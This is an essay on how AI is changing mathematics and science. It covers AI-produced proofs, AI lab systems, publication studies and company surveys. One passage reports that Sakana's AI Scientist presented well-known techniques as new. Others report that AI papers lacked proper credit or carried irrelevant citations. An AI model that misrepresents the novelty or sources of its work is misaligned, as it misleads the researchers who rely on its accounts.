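On 11 September 2026, days after the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026), who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed.

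Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, gives a good example of what they fear losing. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but along the way he discovered a pattern in the differences between powers that helped him with later mathematics. He still refused to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want anyone to call that second temperament wrong. (OpenAI gives him early access to models but has never paid him.)

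In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further and welcomes the change. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. In his view, a computer-verified proof produced by a machine adds to their tools in the same way. If the most celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he counts that as a discovery too. In the same piece, M. Levent Doğan of LMU Munich agrees with the medallists about understanding but asks why they blame the machines, when universities have rewarded the number of papers for decades.

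Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when OpenAI proved it. Her husband, Aaronson, published the messages she sent him that night. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and she called its central construction "some alien craziness". She also thought mathematics could become heavenly for people who have creative ideas and let AI check and implement them. Aaronson reported that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs OpenAI released that day.

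Their accounts matter for the question of speed. If progress means knowing which statements are true, mathematics has sped up enormously. If it means that mathematicians understand why, the slow step is now reading, and faster proof-writing only lengthens the queue. The supply of readers may even shrink. Jacob Tsimerman gave up research right after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoys, as Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*

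Mathematicians also argue about credit. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant. There is also no settled rule about authorship. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Credit matters here because an AI that relies heavily on uncredited human work has done less of the research than its announcement suggests.

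### AI scientists in the laboratory

An AI scientist is a system that chooses hypotheses, plans or runs tests and interprets the results with little human direction. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, shows how one works. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, describes its search for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision:

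1. Researchers chose the disease.
2. Robin searched the literature and proposed a strategy, which was to make certain cells in the retina clear away more debris.
3. Researchers ran the first experiments.
4. Robin recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that blocks a group of enzymes, the ROCK enzymes.
5. Researchers took the measurements, and the analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells to get rid of fats.
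6. Robin suggested two more drugs, ripasudil and KL001. Researchers found that ripasudil had the same effect on that gene.

FutureHouse said the work took about two and a half months from the first idea to a finished manuscript. That is fast, but the result is preliminary evidence from cells in a dish. Ripasudil was also not a big step from the first compound, since it blocks the same enzymes and doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma.

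Three other systems divide the work differently:

| System | Finding | Who chose the question | Who ran the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (Sakana AI) | Results good enough for a machine-learning workshop | The system, on a topic set by people | The system, on a computer |
| Co-Scientist (Google) | Compounds that act on leukaemia cells and on scarred liver tissue | Researchers | Researchers |
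| 950 Claude agents (Anthropic) | A repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme | The agents, within molecular biology | Anthropic's scientists |

Sakana's system is the most independent, because its experiments consist of code. Reviewers for a 2025 workshop scored one of its three submitted papers above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel et al., 2025) found that 42% of an earlier version's experiments failed because of coding errors, and that the system presented well-known techniques as new.

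Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank ideas. It suggested the compound KIRA6 as a treatment for an aggressive leukaemia. When researchers tried KIRA6 on several lines of cancer cells, one line responded clearly and others much less. In miniature livers grown from human cells, two of three drugs Co-Scientist had recommended reduced scarring. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that scientists already knew these drugs could do that.

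On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had taken 21 hours to find a genetic pattern that it said nobody had described before and compared to the one that led to CRISPR. Biologists objected that related work already existed and that the comparison was inflated. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that one of them wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The history of CRISPR supports that view, since roughly 25 years passed between its discovery and its use in gene editing. Still, narrowing millions of sequences down to one worth studying has some value, and 21 hours is very little time for it.

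These complaints are mostly about novelty, but accuracy is a problem too. Mitchener and colleagues had outside scientists check individual statements from reports by Kosmos, a successor to Robin. Unlike case reports, *Kosmos* (2025) gives a success rate, with 79% of the statements judged accurate overall. Accuracy was lowest, at 58%, for statements that interpreted the evidence, which is the part of the work that most resembles having an idea.

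### Why the laboratory loop is harder to close

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a system can check each candidate at negligible cost, often immediately. Each biomedical test is "slow, costly, and partially informative", and a system has to learn from results that are few, late and noisy.

The earlier example, in which three of 3,000 hypotheses are right, shows how much noise matters. If a laboratory could test them all, with a test that never misses a right one but wrongly passes 5% of the others, it would get three true hits and about 150 false ones. Lean would have returned only the three. The laboratory would need a second, slower round of experiments to tell the true hits from the false ones, and laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test.

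Faster reading and planning also doesn't shorten the experiments themselves, though AI can sometimes run those as well. OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested over 36,000 recipes for making a protein without living cells and cut the cost by 40%. The result is useful, but the problem was well suited to a closed loop because it had a single number to improve and a quick test for it. The A-Lab's robots could also work nonstop, but their speed helped much less because the measurements were hard to interpret.

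### Answering questions and asking them

Some of the industry's best-known sceptics made their case before the autumn proofs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in March 2025 that larger language models would have enormous memories but would not invent solutions to new problems. That is now wrong as a claim about AI systems built on these models. Moshkovitz saw that the Unique Games proof used a code unlike any she knew, which OpenAI's model could not have looked up. LeCun could fairly reply that a language model working with a proof checker is more than a language model.

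In *The Einstein AI model* that month, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compared language models to excellent students, who answer what teachers ask but rarely question it. In October 2025 he still thought the models were unlikely to make scientific breakthroughs. Hassabis has similarly said that coming up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis is harder than proving one. He has proposed training a model only on what physicists knew in 1911 to test whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

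Proving an old conjecture doesn't show whether AI can come up with new questions and ideas. Riemann posed his question in 1859 and Erdős his in 1946, and people also posed the other famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Manyika (2026) notes in *Introductory Notes* that the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton suspects that teaching AI our current theories keeps it from finding radically different ones. Mathematicians also contribute more than theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that the real innovation in his own most original paper was a set of definitions, which later appeared in a 700-page book.

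A little evidence points the other way. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it produced a related result that nobody had asked for. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that after OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture, mathematicians used the model's idea to construct a counterexample to a different conjecture. An AI's answer can evidently start a new line of work, even if people have to notice where it leads.

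How much this matters depends on the field. Amodei's forecast for medicine does not need an AI Einstein, because the discoveries it relies on are mostly tools such as gene editing, and biologists have plenty of questions to work on. In mathematics, the 17 million lines of Lean may offer a better test than Hassabis's. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new kind of mathematics or a connection nobody had seen. Mathematicians are now reading Alpöge's proof to find out whether it contains either.

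## What trials, publication records and surveys show across science

To measure how AI affects the pace of science as a whole, researchers have to compare what large numbers of scientists produce with and without it. Randomised trials give the cleanest comparison because they assign access to AI at random, but researchers have run very few of them on scientists.

### Two trials, one of them withdrawn

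Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a very large trial, described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. It covered 31,020 papers posted in the first half of 2024 on arXiv, a public archive of papers that mostly have not yet been peer reviewed. For about half the papers, the team emailed the scientists a link to AI-written comments on their work. The other scientists received no email. Over the next month, papers in the first group averaged 0.044 new versions and papers in the second 0.039. That is a 12.55% rise from a very low base, equal to five extra revisions per 1,000 papers, or fewer than 80 across the 15,542 papers that received comments.

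Some authors may have revised only because an email reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues doubt this explains the whole effect, since the extra revisions tended to change content and not just wording, though they call that evidence exploratory. The average also includes people who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. The clearest gains, of about 20%, came from authors outside English-speaking countries and from those with less experience or fewer citations. The effect was about zero for papers with an author in an English-speaking country. Perhaps well-connected scientists already get this kind of advice from colleagues.

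The trial measured only whether scientists act on AI advice when revising papers, so it doesn't show whether AI leads to more discoveries. It also used models from 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

For half a year, economists thought they had a randomized trial of AI's effect on scientific discovery. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. According to the paper, a large American company gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. Groups of teams received it in random order, so that teams still waiting could serve as the comparison. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company built 17% more product prototypes. The paper also reported that the best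 scientists nearly doubled their output while the weakest third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists enjoyed their work less.

Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in public. In January 2025, a computer scientist asked them questions they could not answer, and they took the matter to the university. Quanta Magazine was still describing the experiment at the end of April, in *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions*. On 16 May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv and from the journal considering it. MIT did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy.

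That leaves no sound trial of whether AI raises the rate of discovery inside a company. Older articles still cite the 44% figure, but it is unreliable. The study's design was good, though, and any company that introduces a new tool in stages could actually carry it out.

### Three times as many papers

Without trials, researchers fall back on the publication record. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, and it flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

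Productive scientists may have taken up AI first, since they tend to have more students, more money and better computers. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers looked alike and still found an advantage for AI users, but they concede that they cannot fully establish what caused it. They make the problem worse by counting anyone who has published an AI-assisted paper as an AI user, because people who publish a lot have more chances to qualify. If AI made no difference and 0.75% of papers used it at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with three papers a 2% chance. AI users would therefore look much more productive than other scientists.

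The worry that AI narrows science comes mainly from the same study. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of the space a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI needs data, so its users choose subjects where data are plentiful.

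The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are still under 1% of the total, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Part of the gap could come from shared vocabulary, since a program will rate abstracts that all mention neural networks as somewhat similar. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) compare the narrowing with Hill and Stein's finding that AlphaFold2 drew biologists towards proteins without known structures. The two results are compatible because most AI tools rely on existing data, whereas AlphaFold2 supplied data that had been missing. Mohnen and Gans, however, doubt that AlphaFold2 led researchers into new areas.

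Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report a more positive result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* They scored over a million papers for creativity, defined as novelty combined with usefulness. They counted a paper as novel if it combined existing knowledge in unusual ways or introduced new phrases, and used citations as a proxy for usefulness. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth, a large difference given that the average paper has a 10% chance by definition.

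AI papers can be both more creative and more alike because Ding and colleagues score each paper separately, while Hao and colleagues measure the spread of a whole group. If 100 laboratories each become the first in their specialty to try the same kind of neural network, every paper combines things that nobody had combined before, but the 100 papers still resemble one another. This also suggests a reason to discount the creativity scores, since bringing AI into a field almost automatically counts as an unusual combination. Ding and colleagues found that papers using AI as a ready-made tool did best on new combinations, while papers that adapted AI to a problem in their field did relatively better on new concepts.

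Both studies mostly describe older machine learning. Hao and colleagues call their post-ChatGPT results preliminary, and Ding and colleagues included only papers with a ten-year citation count, which skews their sample towards older work. For language models, the best figures come from Kusumegi and colleagues, who studied 2.1 million preprints. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists who adopted language models produced 24 to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers. Polished prose used to be a sign of a good paper, but in AI-assisted manuscripts complex language now tends to go with weaker content.

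### Why more papers need not mean more progress

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the number of papers published is any guide to scientific progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that scientists publish vastly more than they did a century ago, while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat or fallen. They think the bottleneck is the time people need to understand new work, test it and build on it. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a road when the toll booth is causing the jam.

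In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan listed 294 papers across 17 fields in which machine-learning results looked better than they should have because information from the test data had leaked into the training data. Scientists who can apply a model without understanding it can now make this mistake faster. References are also becoming less reliable. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023.

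Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest on how to measure progress. One popular index counts a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, and critics have traced much of the decline in that index to gaps in the databases. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues that growth takes ever more researchers also suggests that progress is slowing, and it doesn't depend on citations. AI might also relieve more bottlenecks, by checking proofs or finding errors in papers before anyone relies on them. But scientists have less reason to use it for that. Aiken and colleagues (2026) note in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the pressure to publish rewards speed and volume whatever the effect on rigour.

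### What scientists say about their own work

In the autumn of 2026, three AI companies published studies of how scientists use their products. Google published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) in September. In November, Anthropic published *How scientists use Claude* (2026) and OpenAI published *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026).

| Study | Who ran it | Usage data | Survey |
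|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues | Google and Google DeepMind, with MIT FutureTech | Scientific work among 15 million Gemini interactions | Over 600 scientists |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions with Claude | 528 researchers |
| Liao and colleagues | OpenAI | 580,186 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 of those scientists |

All three companies sell the tools they studied. OpenAI's sample is the most one-sided, because the scientists in it had applied for special access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI.

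Scientists in the Google survey said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If a week's work used to take 40 hours and now takes 33, they are about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's respondents estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Both figures can be right if AI helps with only part of the week. For example, cutting 15 hours of work to eight saves seven hours and makes that work about 1.9 times as fast.

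People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to be cautious about every self-reported figure. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville makes the same objection to the OpenAI study in Xu (2026), a *China Science Daily* report titled *580,000 ChatGPT Messages Reveal How Scientists Use AI*, and adds that AI enthusiasts are especially poor judges.

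The most quoted figure is that 98% of OpenAI's respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Liao and colleagues asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and to say how much sooner it would come with AI. The 98% includes everyone who expected any gain at all. About half expected to save three to six years, a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5 times. Another 22% expected to save seven to ten years. A tenfold speed-up would mean saving nine years, so at least 78% of these volunteers, who are keener on AI than most scientists, expected less than that.

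### Checking, and the queue for the laboratory

Scientists spend part of the time that AI saves them checking its work. Around 45% of OpenAI's respondents said that having to check or correct answers limited the tool's value. In the message records, when scientists sent another message on a task, they asked for clarification, checking or changes about a third of the time. They asked AI to carry out a whole research project on its own in 0.4% of messages.

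Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This is the bottleneck argument applied to a single laboratory. If a group has ten ideas a month and can test eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas and the group can still test only eight, the backlog grows by 12. The extra ideas have some value if AI can also identify the eight most promising. But the surveyed scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, which would fit with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe.

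Scientists use Claude relatively little for coming up with ideas and gathering data, which they rate as the most important parts of their work. Hermle and colleagues used Anthropic's data to compare what scientists use Claude for with how they spend their research time. Writing takes up 16% of that time but accounts for 32% of Claude sessions, while gathering data takes up 29% of the time and accounts for under 12% of sessions. Scientists hardly use Claude at all for physical tasks. A language model sorted the sessions, and in a test on invented transcripts it got the exact task wrong about three times in ten, though it was more reliable about the field.

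Hermle and colleagues then put these data into an economic model. With current abilities, AI would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If it took over every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise up to 15- or 16-fold. They present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. If gathering data still took 29% of the original working time and everything else became instant, a single project would go about 3.5 times as fast. Some data gathering is purely digital, so the limit on this speedup is higher in some fields, but the calculation counts only hours of work, not the months spent waiting for results.

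*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) uses data from outside the AI companies: the answers of 3,785 doctoral students in science, engineering and medicine to *Nature*'s 2025 survey of graduate students. The largest group were comfortable using AI to find and summarise papers, but not to write them, analyse data or design experiments. Yet writing and data analysis dominate the records of Claude use. This difference may be because attitudes changed in a year, or because many students avoid the tools and so are missing from company data. The students also chose to take part, and they were asked what they were comfortable with, so the survey can't show whether AI made anyone faster.

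### Government programmes

Governments are funding some of the resources that these surveys suggest are scarce. In November 2025, the United States launched the Genesis Mission to connect its national research system's supercomputers, datasets and robotic laboratories. Anthropic, a partner in the programme, describes it as a multi-billion-dollar initiative. The Department of Energy, which runs it, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. That goal is ambitious, but a tenfold increase would require productivity five times higher than the target.

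China's science ministry and its main research funder started an AI-for-science programme in 2023, and the government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan added support for scientific AI models and shared datasets. Britain's AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025, sets aside up to £137 million for data, computing, training and automated laboratories. Its first goal is to be able, by 2030, to get drugs ready for trials within 100 days, which would not shorten the trials themselves.

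Shared datasets address the data shortage that steers AI users towards the same few topics, and automated laboratories could test the backlog of hypotheses. Computing mostly speeds up steps that are already fast. The American and British programmes are only about a year old, so any effect on discovery would not yet appear in publication records.
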